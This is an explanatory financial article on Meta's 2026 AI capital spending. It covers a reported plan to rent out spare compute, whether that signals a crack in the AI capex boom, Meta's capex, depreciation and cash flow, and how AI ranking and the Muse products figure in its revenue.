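# Meta's AI spending in 2026 and whether the AI capex boom is cracking

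## What was reported in July 2026 and what ZeroHedge asked

Meta Platforms, the American owner of Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, is one of the biggest spenders in the AI investment boom, in which a few technology companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars a year into data centers and chips. On 1 July 2026 Bloomberg News reported that Meta was preparing to rent some of its AI computing power to outsiders. The same day the financial website ZeroHedge asked whether this was the first crack in the boom. If a company that had been buying all the computing power it could get now had some left over, perhaps the whole industry had bought too much.

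### A company that lives on advertising

Meta (2026) reported revenue of $201.0 billion for 2025, of which $196.2 billion, or 97.6%, came from advertising. The apps brought in another $2.6 billion from other sources. Reality Labs, the division that makes virtual-reality and augmented-reality devices, brought in $2.2 billion and lost $19.2 billion over the year. Meta divides its accounts between the apps and Reality Labs, with no line for a cloud business. Advertising's share has hardly changed since. In the third quarter of 2026, it contributed $63.06 billion of $64.60 billion in revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026).

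A cloud business rents out computers, storage and software over the internet. Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, have spent decades building theirs. According to TechRadar, Amazon has a third of the market, and Microsoft and Google together have another third. When one of these companies builds more computing capacity than its own products need, its cloud customers may rent the rest. Meta has had no such customers, so it has to recover the cost of whatever it builds through better advertising or its own AI products. That is why a plan to sell computing power to outsiders was news.

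### The vocabulary of the build-out

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lasting assets such as buildings, chips and network equipment. Meta's figure also includes principal payments on finance leases, because these pay for property and equipment that it leases instead of buying outright. By that definition, its capex rose from $39.2 billion in 2024 to $72.2 billion in 2025.

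In January, Meta forecast that it would spend $115 billion to $135 billion in 2026. Meta (2026) raised that range to $125 billion to $145 billion with its first-quarter results. This forecast was still current on 1 July, although some of that day's coverage used the January numbers. Even the low end of the newer range is over 70% more than Meta spent in 2025. EconoTimes reported that Meta raised the low end again in October, to $135 billion.

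Much of the money buys computing power, or compute, which is the processing capacity of AI chips, whether owned or rented. The usual chip is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, but they suit AI because they do many simple calculations at once. Developers use them to train a model and then to run it each time someone asks it something. Rental prices are usually per GPU per hour.

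Builders measure a large data center by the electricity it can draw, in gigawatts. One gigawatt could power hundreds of thousands of homes, according to Sharon Goldman's *Why Meta is positioning itself as an AI infrastructure giant* (Fortune, 2026). Hyperscalers are the few companies that build on the largest scale: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle. A neocloud is a younger company whose main business is renting out AI chips. Fierce Network's *Meta is building a cloud business to sell excess compute capacity* names CoreWeave, Nebius, Lambda, Crusoe and Vultr as examples. Hyperscalers also rent from neoclouds, and Meta is a large customer of CoreWeave.

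Customers who do not want to rent chips can pay for hosted models instead. The provider runs an AI model on its own machines, and the customer's software sends it requests through an API, an interface between programs. The provider usually charges by the number of tokens in both the request and the answer. A token is a small piece of text, often a word or part of one. "Token demand", a phrase that recurs in arguments about the boom, therefore roughly means how much people are using AI models.

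### What Bloomberg reported

In the Bloomberg story, which Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished in full, Riley Griffin and Kurt Wagner reported that Meta was forming a business to earn revenue from excess computing power. They described two forms the business might take.

One option is to host AI models for developers, as Amazon does with Bedrock. Meta would operate the data centers and chips, offer a range of models including its own Muse Spark family, and charge developers for access. The other is to sell "raw" capacity, as CoreWeave does, to customers who rent the machines and bring their own models and software.

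Only renting out raw capacity bears directly on whether Meta has a surplus. A company that rents out bare chips has decided that somebody else can make better use of them, at least for the length of the contract. Most AI developers routinely sell access to their models through an API, so if Meta had only opened a service for Muse Spark, few people would have concluded that it had built too much.

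Griffin and Wagner relied on people familiar with the matter, who asked not to be named because the details were not public. A Meta spokesperson declined to comment. The reporters added that the plans were still in development and the strategy could change. People had also spoken to CNBC, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta shares jump 9% on reported plan to offer AI infrastructure services* (2026). Nobody reported a price or a launch date, and The Next Web's *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute* (2026) called it a report rather than a product.

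ZeroHedge went further, opening its post by saying that Meta "announces it is to build a cloud business" and later referring to "confessions" of excess capacity. As of 1 July, Meta had not announced a cloud business or admitted to having excess capacity. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had told shareholders in May that selling compute was an option if Meta ever overbuilt, but that so far the company had a use for what it owned.

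Public confirmation came later that month and was more tentative than ZeroHedge's wording. Dina (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg* that on 9 July Zuckerberg said selling access to computing power "makes sense" and that Meta was exploring it. On the earnings call of 29 July, Meta (2026) listed APIs, business agents and "potentially selling compute directly" among the things it might offer companies. Bloomberg therefore had the direction right, but at the end of July it was still unsettled whether Meta would rent out raw capacity at all.

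### The name Meta Compute

July coverage of the plan often linked it to Meta Compute, which was wrongly described as new or as a rental business. The Next Web wrote of "a new unit called Meta Compute", and Dina described a venture with that name for renting out spare capacity. Zuckerberg had announced Meta Compute on 12 January 2026 as the organization that would build Meta's AI infrastructure and oversee its data centers and supplier partnerships around the world, according to a Reuters report in DZRH News' *Meta unveils 'Meta Compute' initiative to build AI infrastructure* (2026). "Meta is planning to build tens of gigawatts this decade," he wrote in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware, with hundreds of gigawatts or more to follow.

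Santosh Janardhan, Meta's head of infrastructure, remained in charge of system design, custom chips, and building and running the data centers. Daniel Gross, who joined Meta in 2025, took on planning how much computing power Meta will need years from now, where to build it, and how to secure scarce chips and energy. Dina Powell McCormick, the company's new president, was to work with governments on financing and deployment. Griffin and Wagner described the rental plan as part of this organization's work.

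Meta Compute existed before July, which matters to ZeroHedge's question. The people whose job was to obtain more capacity were now also considering how to sell some. That is a smaller change than creating a unit to sell off a surplus, and there had been hints of it. In January Lane Dilg, a former head of infrastructure policy at OpenAI, told Sharon Goldman that Meta was treating infrastructure as an investment portfolio rather than simply a cost. Gross had done something similar with the investor Nat Friedman. They had built up a stock of more than 4,000 GPUs, the Andromeda Cluster, and made it available to the start-ups in their portfolio at below-market rates. The investor Michael Burry instead took the same announcement as a bad sign and predicted that Meta's return on invested capital would crash.

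### What ZeroHedge argued

ZeroHedge is a financial news and commentary site, founded in 2009, with a long record of gloomy predictions about markets. Its writers share the pen name Tyler Durden. *Did META Just Expose The First Crack In the AI CapEx Boom?* (Durden, 2026), posted on 1 July, consists mostly of quotations. Some come from the Bloomberg story. Much of the argument comes from Rich Privorotsky, who heads the "1-Delta" desk at Goldman Sachs, which trades products whose prices move one for one with the shares or indexes behind them. Privorotsky had been making these points before the news about Meta broke, and his remarks are mostly conditional. The post doesn't name the source of another quotation, on how investors might end the boom.

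Four claims make up the argument.

1. **Spare capacity at Meta contradicts the belief that compute is scarce.** Privorotsky calls scarcity the market's central premise, and Durden asks whether Meta has just shattered it. He suggests that capex has "perhaps overshot token demand", and points to SpaceX, which had already begun leasing out computing power of its own. The difficulty is the step from one company to the market. A landlord can have an empty flat in a city with a housing shortage. Semafor's *Meta cashes in on its excesses* (2026) read the same news as a sign that too few people were using Meta's own models, which would be a problem for Meta and would leave the shortage elsewhere untouched.

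2. **Falling rental prices would confirm the surplus.** If compute stays scarce, Privorotsky reasons, its price should hold firm and justify more building. If supply grows and rents drift down, the story of a shortage is in trouble. He noted that an index of the cost of renting Nvidia's H100, a widely used GPU, had been slipping for a couple of days. This is the most testable part of the argument, though a couple of days is very little to go on.

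3. **Hardware makers would suffer first.** One company's capex is another's sales. In August 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street faces an AI reality check from Meta* (2025), forecasters expected Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon to spend $400 billion on AI in the following year, money that would show up as revenue at suppliers such as Nvidia and Broadcom. The ten largest companies in the S&P 500 index made up nearly 40% of its value and were each other's customers, so that a pullback by one could hurt earnings across the group. Privorotsky sees the greater danger with the suppliers, because investors have priced them for lasting scarcity. He expects the hyperscalers to come out of this phase as winners, a view that sits awkwardly beside ZeroHedge's own prediction that admissions of excess capacity will "crush" the dreams behind the capex cycle.

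4. **Investors will reward the first company to slow down, and others will follow.** Hyperscalers feel that they must keep spending to stay competitive, according to the unattributed quotation, while falling token prices pass the benefits to users. The first to show that it can spend less would see its shares rise, and its rivals would take the hint. The quotation calls this reflexivity, a term that the investor George Soros made popular for the way in which market prices can change the very conditions they are supposed to reflect.

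These are two different ways for a boom to end, though ZeroHedge treats them as one story. In the first, companies have built more than customers want, so chips stand idle and rental prices fall. In the second, the boom can stall without a surplus. The cause is "not a lack of demand" but investors deciding that additional spending will earn too little. Evidence that every GPU in the country is busy would count heavily against a glut but would barely weaken the argument about investors.

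The events of 1 July don't fully fit either version. Meta's shares rose almost 9% that day while those of CoreWeave and Nebius fell sharply, SiliconANGLE reported. Meta had not slowed its spending, and investors were responding to the prospect of new revenue from what it had already decided to build.

### What would count as a crack

Here, a "crack" means any of three kinds of evidence that the boom in AI capital spending is beginning to give way.

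The clearest sign that the boom is cracking would be lower spending plans. Hyperscalers publish capex forecasts and revise them during the year, so a retreat would show up as a cut to this year's or next year's forecast. The reason for the cut also matters, since one caused by late deliveries of electrical transformers or chips doesn't mean the company has lost confidence in the buildout.

Falling prices for compute would be another sign that the boom is cracking. The price of the same chip on similar terms would have to fall for months, and by more than the usual discount after a faster chip goes on sale. Such a fall would show supply overtaking demand, even if companies were still announcing new data centers.

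Construction could also stop for lack of funding, regardless of demand for AI. Much of it depends on borrowed money, and lenders could refuse to lend or set terms so expensive that companies cancel projects.

By this measure, neither a plan to rent out capacity nor a one-day fall in chip shares is yet a crack. Meta could rent out machines at a profit because compute is scarce, or at a loss because it is not, and the Bloomberg report alone was not enough to determine which.

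## How the spending reaches Meta's profit and cash flow

Meta has not cut its spending plans since the Bloomberg report, and has twice raised the low end of its 2026 capex forecast. In the third quarter, building data centers and buying chips pushed its capex above the cash its operations brought in. Operating profit fell by 37%, mostly because of a legal settlement over teenagers' mental health. Very little of the cost of this year's building has been deducted from profit so far.

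### Four forecasts for one year

In October 2025, before it had a 2026 capex figure to give investors, Meta (2025) said that the dollar growth in capex would be "notably larger" in 2026 than in 2025. Its need for computing power had increased since the previous quarter, and it planned to build more capacity and rent more from cloud providers. Capex grew by $33 billion in 2025, so the forecast implied a 2026 total well above $105 billion.

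In January, Meta forecast 2026 capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion. It attributed the growth in spending to its core business and to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that develops its AI models. In April, Meta raised the range to $125 billion to $145 billion because it expected to pay more for components during the year and, to a lesser extent, because it expected extra data center costs for capacity it would need in later years.

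Meta's April release did not specify which components had become more expensive. Memory chips are the likely candidate, since AI data centers had made them scarce. If Meta orders the same number of servers and the parts inside them cost more, capex rises without adding computing power. The April increase is therefore weaker evidence of growing ambition than it appears. It does suggest that parts were in short supply, because suppliers can rarely raise prices when buyers have plenty of alternatives, but it doesn't settle whether Meta itself had overbuilt.

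In July Meta (2026) raised the low end of its forecast to $130 billion and left the high end unchanged, without giving a reason in its release. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, told analysts on Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that infrastructure planning remained "highly dynamic" and that the forecast still covered a range of outcomes. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reported that Meta raised the low end again in October, to $135 billion.

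The high end of the range has stood at $145 billion since April. The midpoint rose from $125 billion in January to $135 billion in April, $137.5 billion in July and $140 billion in October. Companies usually narrow a forecast as the year goes on because more of the money is already spent, so the July and October changes are not big news in themselves, but they do show that Meta was not falling behind its plan. *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that analysts' average estimate for the year had already reached about $140 billion before the October results, up more than $14 billion since April.

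At that midpoint, Meta's capex would grow by $68 billion in 2026, about twice the increase of the year before.

### What is left for the fourth quarter

The quarterly figures vary more than the annual ones. The table's amounts are in billions of dollars. Operating cash flow is the cash Meta's business brings in after running costs, and free cash flow is what remains after capex. The operating cash flow for the third quarter of 2026 is the sum of the free cash flow and capex that Xinhua reported.

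| Quarter | Capex | Operating cash flow | Free cash flow | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 13.7 | 24.0 | 10.3 | 41% |
| Q2 2025 | 17.0 | 25.6 | 8.5 | 43% |
| Q3 2025 | 19.4 | 30.0 | 10.6 | 40% |
| Q4 2025 | 22.1 | 36.2 | 14.1 | 41% |
| Q1 2026 | 19.8 | 32.2 | 12.4 | 41% |
| Q2 2026 | 31.1 | 31.9 | 0.8 | 31% |
| Q3 2026 | 34.9 | 32.8 | −2.1 | 20% |

Meta spent $85.8 billion on capex in the first nine months of 2026. To finish the year between $135 billion and $145 billion, it has to spend between $49.2 billion and $59.2 billion in the fourth quarter. Even the lower figure is 41% above the third quarter and more than double the fourth quarter of 2025.

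That is a steep climb, but Meta's capex has jumped before. It fell slightly at the start of 2026, then rose 57% in a single quarter. A large server delivery can arrive just before or just after a quarter ends, so missing the range by a few billion dollars might only mean that some invoices arrived in January.

Fourth-quarter spending also affects how to read any forecast for 2027. Li declined to give one in July. Four quarters at the pace implied by the October range would total between $197 billion and $237 billion. Analysts were already expecting something similar that month. *Meta资本支出或大幅上调 2027年规模将超2000亿* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, put their forecasts at $210 billion to $215 billion for 2027 and perhaps $265 billion for 2028. The 2027 figure looks like a rise of about half on 2026, but it averages about $53 billion a quarter, which is no more than Meta is likely to spend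 in the last three months of this year.

To spot a planned slowdown, it therefore helps to compare a 2027 forecast with the latest quarters as well as with the whole of 2026. A forecast of $180 billion, for example, would be nearly 30% above the 2026 midpoint, and most journalists would report it as another increase. But it would average $45 billion a quarter, less than the minimum that the October range implies for the fourth quarter of 2026, so suppliers of chips and servers would experience a slowdown.

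### How a dollar of capex becomes a cost

When Meta buys a server, its cash falls right away but its profit doesn't. Accountants treat the server as an asset that will help earn revenue for years, so they spread its cost over those years. The share subtracted from profit each year is called depreciation.

1. Meta pays the supplier. Its cash goes down, and the property and equipment on its balance sheet go up by the same amount. Profit doesn't change.
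2. The server goes into use, and depreciation begins. A half-finished data center causes no depreciation, and land never does.
3. Each quarter, Meta charges a slice of the cost against profit. Under the usual straight-line method, the yearly slice is the cost divided by the number of years that the company expects to use the asset, its useful life. No cash moves at this stage.
4. When the useful life ends, the charges stop. If the asset loses its value early, the company has to write off some or all of the remaining cost at once.

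Suppose Meta pays for $11 billion of servers and a $3 billion building and starts using them all on the first day of a year. If it depreciates the servers over five and a half years, the useful life it adopted for certain servers and network equipment at the start of 2025, and the building over 30 years, annual depreciation is $2 billion for the servers and $100 million for the building.

In the first year, cash falls by $14 billion, but profit before tax falls by only $2.1 billion. The same $2.1 billion comes off profit in each of the next four years. In the sixth year the servers reach the end of their useful life, and the charge drops to $1.1 billion. After that, only the charge for the building remains, at $100 million a year for another 24 years, which brings the total charged to $14 billion.

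Suppose Meta repeats the purchase every year. Its capex stays flat at $14 billion, but depreciation doubles to $4.2 billion in the second year, as the second batch joins the first, and reaches $10.5 billion in the fifth. A company in Meta's position could freeze its capex now and still see rising depreciation reduce its profit for most of the decade.

The result depends heavily on the servers' estimated useful life. If it were four years instead of five and a half, depreciation on the same servers would be $2.75 billion a year, which would reduce annual profit by another $750 million, but the cash spent would be the same. An optimistic estimate can therefore overstate profit in the early years of a build-out and lead to a write-off later.

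Buildings reduce annual profit much less than chips and servers do, because their cost is spread over decades. This helps explain how Meta is planning for the years after 2027. Li told analysts in July that Meta was securing land and power and laying the foundations of data centers and networks, while leaving decisions about chips for 2028 and beyond until later. Chips and servers account for most of the spending that quickly reduces profit, so delaying those purchases leaves the larger commitment undecided. Meta still pays cash for the buildings as it builds them.

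Depreciation is also the same whether a machine is busy or idle. Once Meta has bought a GPU it doesn't need, it can reduce the effect on profit only by finding a use for it, renting it out or selling it.

### How little of the bill has arrived

Meta's actual depreciation is still early on the same curve. Depreciation and amortization, which includes a similar yearly charge for intangible assets such as acquired technology, came to $18.6 billion in 2025. It was $6.0 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6.4 billion in the second. The second-quarter figure was up 46% from a year earlier, while capex was up 83%. Over the first half of 2026, Meta spent $50.9 billion in cash on capex and charged $12.4 billion of depreciation and amortization against profit, or about 24 cents for every dollar of capex. Most of that charge was for purchases made in earlier years.

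As a rough illustration, if two-thirds of $140 billion in capex went to servers and the rest to buildings, with the useful lives in the example, this one year's spending would add about $18.5 billion a year in depreciation once everything was in use. That is nearly as much as Meta's depreciation on all its assets in 2025. Total depreciation will rise by somewhat less, because older servers will meanwhile become fully depreciated.

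Meta doesn't always pay for equipment when it receives it, either. In the first half of 2026, property and equipment on its balance sheet grew by $49.3 billion after depreciation, while capex minus depreciation and amortization was only $38.6 billion. Much of the gap is probably equipment that Meta had received but not yet paid for, along with new finance leases, which enter capex only as Meta repays them. Meta's unpaid bills to suppliers rose from $8.9 billion to $15.9 billion over the same six months. Some of the heavy capex in the third quarter may therefore have paid for equipment that Meta already had in June.

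Some AI costs reduce profit sooner than capital spending does. When Meta rents GPUs from a cloud provider, it generally records the rent as an expense as it uses them. The same goes for electricity, engineers' salaries and fees for using other companies' AI models. In January, Meta forecast total expenses of $162 billion to $169 billion for 2026, up from $117.7 billion in 2025. It attributed most of the growth to infrastructure, which includes cloud rent, depreciation and data center operating costs, followed by pay for technical staff.

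Meta's total costs were $15.0 billion higher in the second quarter than a year earlier. Depreciation and amortization accounted for $2.0 billion of that increase, or 13%. Research and development costs, which include many of Meta's engineers and much of its AI work, rose by $8.7 billion to $21.7 billion. These two amounts overlap because research and development includes some depreciation. Li listed employee pay, infrastructure, legal costs and fees for AI tokens from outside suppliers as the main causes of the overall increase.

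One-off severance costs also reduced the quarter's profit. Meta laid off about 8,000 people in May 2026, roughly a tenth of its staff, at a cost of $1.18 billion, or nearly $150,000 each. Most of them were still included in the headcount of 75,472 at the end of June, and Meta expected the majority to be off it by the end of September. The savings come later and are small compared with the building program. Even if each job had cost $500,000 a year, a deliberately high assumption, Meta would save $4 billion a year, less than a tenth of the capex it must spend in the fourth quarter to reach the bottom of its range.

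### Taking the legal charges out of the margin

Meta's operating margin, which is operating profit as a share of revenue, fell from 40% in the third quarter of 2025 to 20% in the third quarter of 2026. Most of the fall came from a legal settlement rather than AI spending. In August 2026, Meta agreed with a group of state attorneys general to settle litigation over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health, and it recorded a $9.89 billion charge for the agreement that quarter.

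Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion, costs of $51.6 billion and an operating profit of $13.0 billion. Without the settlement charge, operating profit would have been about $22.9 billion, a margin of 35%. The charge accounts for about 15 of the 20 percentage points by which Meta's operating margin fell, and all other factors account for just under five.

Without the charge, operating profit would have grown by 11% over the year instead of falling by 37%. Advertising pushed revenue up by 26%, while costs excluding the charge rose by 36%. Meta's ordinary business was still very profitable and growing, but costs took up a larger share of revenue.

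The second quarter needs a similar correction. Meta reported an operating margin of 31%, down from 43%, but it would have been 35% without $2.40 billion of charges for legal proceedings. Excluding severance costs as well raises the margin to 37%, which still leaves a decline of about six points. With both exclusions, operating profit grows by 9% instead of falling by 8%.

Those six points in the second quarter and five in the third are the closest measure of AI's effect on Meta's margin, but a rough one. Meta doesn't report AI costs separately, and those figures also reflect hiring and other expenses that have little to do with AI. AI also helped bring in advertising revenue, which raises the margin. The adjusted margin fell only slightly in the third quarter, from 37% in the second, much less than the reported margin, which fell from 31% to 20%.

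Legal costs could also cause Meta to miss its forecast that operating profit would rise in 2026 despite its AI spending. In January, April and July, Meta said it expected to exceed its 2025 operating profit of $83.3 billion. It made $54.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it would need more than $28.6 billion in the fourth quarter, or about 38% to 39% of the $73 billion to $76 billion in revenue that it forecast for the quarter. Without the August settlement, $18.8 billion would have been enough.

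Meta's net income is a poor guide to the effects of its AI spending because tax items unrelated to returns on data centers have distorted it. Net income more than tripled in the third quarter, from $2.7 billion to $9.9 billion, because a one-time tax charge of $15.9 billion had depressed it a year earlier. In the first quarter of 2026, an $8.0 billion tax benefit raised it.

### Why the cash ran out in the third quarter

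Meta calculates free cash flow as follows:

Free cash flow = cash from operations − purchases of property and equipment − principal payments on finance leases

Meta's free cash flow fell to $784 million in the second quarter from $8.5 billion a year earlier. Operations generated $31,862 million, from which Meta spent $30,116 million on property and equipment and $962 million on finance lease principal. In the third quarter, free cash flow was about minus $2.1 billion, as operations generated about $32.8 billion and capex was $34.9 billion.

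Depreciation does not reduce free cash flow. Operating cash flow starts from net income, which depreciation has reduced, and adds the depreciation back because it isn't a cash payment. Free cash flow therefore reflects the whole cost of a server when Meta pays for it, while depreciation spreads that cost over the following years' profit. In a rapid build-out, the spending lowers free cash flow before most of it reaches profit.

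Compared with the third quarter of 2025, Meta's operations brought in $2.8 billion more cash, but its capex was $15.5 billion higher, so free cash flow fell by $12.7 billion.

Free cash flow held up partly because Meta was paying less tax. In July 2025, Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which lets companies deduct the cost of equipment and domestic research from their taxable income sooner. Meta expected the Act to reduce its federal tax payments considerably for the rest of 2025 and in later years. In the second quarter of 2026, it paid $1.5 billion in income taxes, down from $5.1 billion a year before. If it had paid $5.1 billion again, free cash flow that quarter would have been about minus $2.9 billion. Part of the tax savings comes from deducting costs earlier, which leaves less to deduct in future.

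Free cash flow also excludes several payments that shareholders might expect it to cover, including $1.35 billion in dividends and $4.3 billion in taxes related to employees' share awards in the second quarter. Meta spent $26.2 billion buying back shares in the first nine months of 2025, and nothing from then until at least June 2026. Ending these optional purchases freed cash without affecting the business, but Meta can't make the same saving twice. It raised $24.9 billion in new debt in the second quarter.

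### How much of the legal bill Meta has paid

A legal charge lowers profit when a loss becomes probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. It lowers free cash flow only when the company pays. The $9.89 billion that reduced Meta's operating margin was an accounting charge, although Gerut blamed the halved margin on billions in legal payments. Under the settlement, Meta will pay the states about $18 billion over the next decade, with the total depending on whether TikTok and YouTube cooperate.

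Spread evenly, the $18 billion comes to $1.8 billion a year, or $450 million a quarter. Meta's cash flow also suggests that it had paid only a small part of the charge by the end of September, because operating cash flow was higher than a year before even though operating profit was $7.5 billion lower. If Meta had paid the full $9.89 billion in the third quarter, its operations would have had to generate nearly $43 billion before the payment. That would be a third more than in the second quarter, on revenue only 6% higher, which is very unlikely. Even if Meta had paid a full year's share of $1.8 billion, free cash flow before that payment would still have been slightly negative. The settlement therefore explains most of the lost profit but, in all likelihood, little of the lost cash.

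Free cash flow should be worse in the fourth quarter, even without legal costs. If operating cash flow grows in line with Meta's revenue forecast, by 22% to 27% over the fourth quarter of 2025, it will reach $44 billion to $46 billion. Meta's October capex range implies spending of at least $49.2 billion in the quarter. Free cash flow would then be between minus $3 billion and minus $15 billion for the quarter, and between plus $8 billion and minus $4 billion for all of 2026, compared with $43.6 billion in 2025 and $52.1 billion in 2024. Meta ended June with $90.3 billion in cash and securities, so a deficit of that size doesn't threaten its ability to pay its bills, but its operations would leave little, if any, cash after capex.

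Hours before Meta published its third-quarter results, a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion in penalties over Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent. A jury had found more than 43 million violations, for which the penalty could have been nearly $220 billion. Meta plans to appeal. The penalty is separate from the youth-safety settlement and exceeds what Meta's third-quarter operating profit would have been without that settlement. It is also more than twice Meta's free cash flow for the first nine months of 2026. If the appeal fails, Meta will have to pay the penalty while spending on data centers already uses nearly everything its advertising business brings in.

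## What Meta earns from the computing power it uses itself

Meta uses some of its computing power to choose the posts, videos and advertisements each person sees, which already makes money. It uses the rest to build general AI models and run assistants on them, which so far brings in very little. Meta doesn't publish how much of its capacity goes to each, and the two increasingly overlap because the company now uses language models to choose advertisements.

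### How a better prediction raises the price of an ad

When someone opens Instagram, Meta's software has a fraction of a second to fill the screen.

1. Retrieval systems cut millions of possible posts and ads down to a short list.
2. Ranking models estimate how likely the person is to respond to each item on the list, for instance by watching a video to the end or buying a product.
3. Meta auctions each advertising slot. An ad's chance of winning depends on both the advertiser's bid and the predicted response.

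Better video ranking keeps people in the app longer, which gives Meta more ad slots to sell. Better ad ranking shows ads to people who are more likely to buy, and advertisers bid more to reach them.

Suppose a shoe shop will spend up to $20 on advertising for each sale. If it makes one sale for every 1,000 times its ad is shown, each showing is worth 2 cents to the shop. If better targeting raises sales by 15%, each showing is worth 2.3 cents. Competing advertisers get the same improvement and also bid more, so much of the gain goes to Meta. The price per ad rises, but the shop pays no more per sale.

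Recommendation systems have traditionally relied on behavior, such as which videos the same people watch, but a new video has no such history. Large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, can analyze the content itself. In July, Susan Li told analysts that Meta was running every public Instagram Feed post and Reel (a short video) through a language model to analyze features such as topic and tone. Meta had also introduced a system that considers ads and a person's preferences together instead of scoring every possible ad separately.

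Li described further changes in October, according to a Chinese financial site's translation of the earnings call, 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026). A new retrieval system on Facebook labels posts by meaning and can find promising ones before many people have reacted to them. It handled about half of Reels traffic and a quarter of the feed posts that come from outside a person's friends.

Li's most important claim in July for the capex question was that Meta's researchers had kept training a large model on recommendation data and observed "healthy scaling laws", meaning that the model improved predictably as they scaled it up. If that continues, buying more chips should keep improving the ads. Li didn't say how large the improvement was or how much computing power it took.

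### The gains Meta has reported

Technology companies usually measure such changes with controlled tests, which compare a random group of users given the new system with others who keep the old one. Li's figures seem to come from such tests, but she didn't describe how Meta had run them. A conversion is a purchase, sign-up or other action that the advertiser wants.

| Change | Where | Reported effect |
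|---|---|---|
| Language models that interpret users' preferences, in early pilots | Instagram ads | 1% more conversions in advertisers' apps |
| New models of users' interests, combined with existing ad-ranking models | Facebook ads | 8.3% more clicks, 15.7% more conversions |
| Ranking model that draws on more of a user's history | Instagram Reels | 0.15% more sessions on Instagram |
| More relevant recommendations | Instagram Reels | Over 4% more watch time |
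| Retrieval based on the meaning of posts | Facebook Reels | 1% more watch time |

The 15.7% rise in conversions is by far the largest effect, and it comes from several changes at once. Revenue wouldn't necessarily rise as much, because an advertiser with a fixed monthly budget gets more sales for the same money, and Meta gains only if the advertiser then spends more. Tests can also overstate the gain. If an ad does better with the group on the new system, it may use up money the advertiser would otherwise have spent on the other group, and that part of the gain disappears once everyone has the new system.

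At the third-quarter rate, Meta's advertising revenue is about $252 billion a year, so a lasting increase of even 1% would add $2.5 billion annually. The 0.15% rise in sessions came from what Li called Meta's largest single ranking improvement on Reels. Meta's gains seem to come from many small improvements and an occasional large one.

### Why 26% growth does not measure AI's share

Zuckerberg went further in July, telling analysts that Meta's ad business was adding more revenue in dollars than any other company's, "so these AI investments are paying off." Advertising revenue again grew strongly in the third quarter, rising 26% from a year earlier. Meta showed ads 10% more often and charged 14% more per showing on average, which together account for the increase, allowing for rounding.

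| Growth over a year earlier | Impressions | Price per ad | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 14% | 10% | 26% |
| Q1 2026 | 19% | 12% | 33% |
| Q2 2026 | 14% | 12% | 28% |
| Q3 2026 | 10% | 14% | 26% |

PPC Land's *meta reports 26 revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge* reported that Meta's revenue had also grown 26% in the third quarter of 2025. Its quarterly capex was then little more than half as high. If AI spending directly determined growth, growth should have sped up as capex rose.

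That comparison is a little unfair to Meta. Chips that it paid for in September could hardly have added much ad revenue by the end of the month, and the same percentage growth is harder to sustain as a company gets larger. Revenue rose by $13.4 billion in the latest quarter, compared with about $10.6 billion a year before. Meta may also have lost users and advertisers to competitors if it hadn't improved its systems, in which case AI contributed more than the growth figures show.

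But several other things also raised revenue. Meta had 3% more daily users than a year earlier. It adjusted how many ads it shows and where, and in the second quarter it finished introducing ads worldwide on Threads, its text-based social network. Li also credited a better economy for part of the rise in ad prices. At constant exchange rates, first-quarter revenue would have grown 29% instead of 33%, according to The Globe and Mail's *Meta (META) Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

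The average price also depends on where Meta shows its ads, because ads cost much less in Asia than in North America. In the third quarter of 2025, impressions grew 23% and prices rose 1% in the Asia-Pacific region, while impressions grew 8% and prices rose 13% in the United States and Canada. When growth in cheaper markets slows, the worldwide average goes up even if no advertiser pays more. This may explain part of the latest 14% increase.

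Revenue passing through AI tools doesn't measure AI's contribution either. In July Li said that Advantage+, which automates advertising campaigns, was handling over $75 billion a year. PPC Land put Meta's fully automated AI ad tools at $60 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Some of that money is new, but many advertisers would have bought ads anyway and just stopped setting up their campaigns by hand.

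Meta could measure what its new ranking models are worth better than anyone outside the company. It could keep a small group of users on last year's models for a whole year and publish the difference in revenue per person, which would give investors a fair estimate.

### Muse Spark, Muse and Muse Wonder

Several of Meta's general AI products have similar names. Muse Spark is a language model, Muse is an agent that carries out tasks for its user, and Muse Wonder is a newer, more capable model.

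Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 and put it into Meta AI, the free assistant in its apps. By late July, the assistant had 60% more daily users than before Meta rebuilt it, although Zuckerberg didn't give the starting number. In October he said the time each person spent with the assistant had doubled since April.

The Muse agent followed on 8 September, for adults in the United States. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that people give it instructions in its own app or through WhatsApp, and that it can book travel, fill out forms and negotiate for them. Muse does this on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that Meta sets aside for each user. According to *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026), the agent originally ran on Muse Spark, and a second agent, Sentinel, helps prevent it from doing anything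 online that the user hasn't approved. All this takes far more computing power than answering a single question.

*Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts by 21 October. Zuckerberg said that about a quarter of them use it on any given day, and that people were sticking with it at more than twice the rate of early Threads users. Roughly 2.5 million daily users is a fast start for a product six weeks old, but it is fewer than one for every thousand people who use Meta's apps each day.

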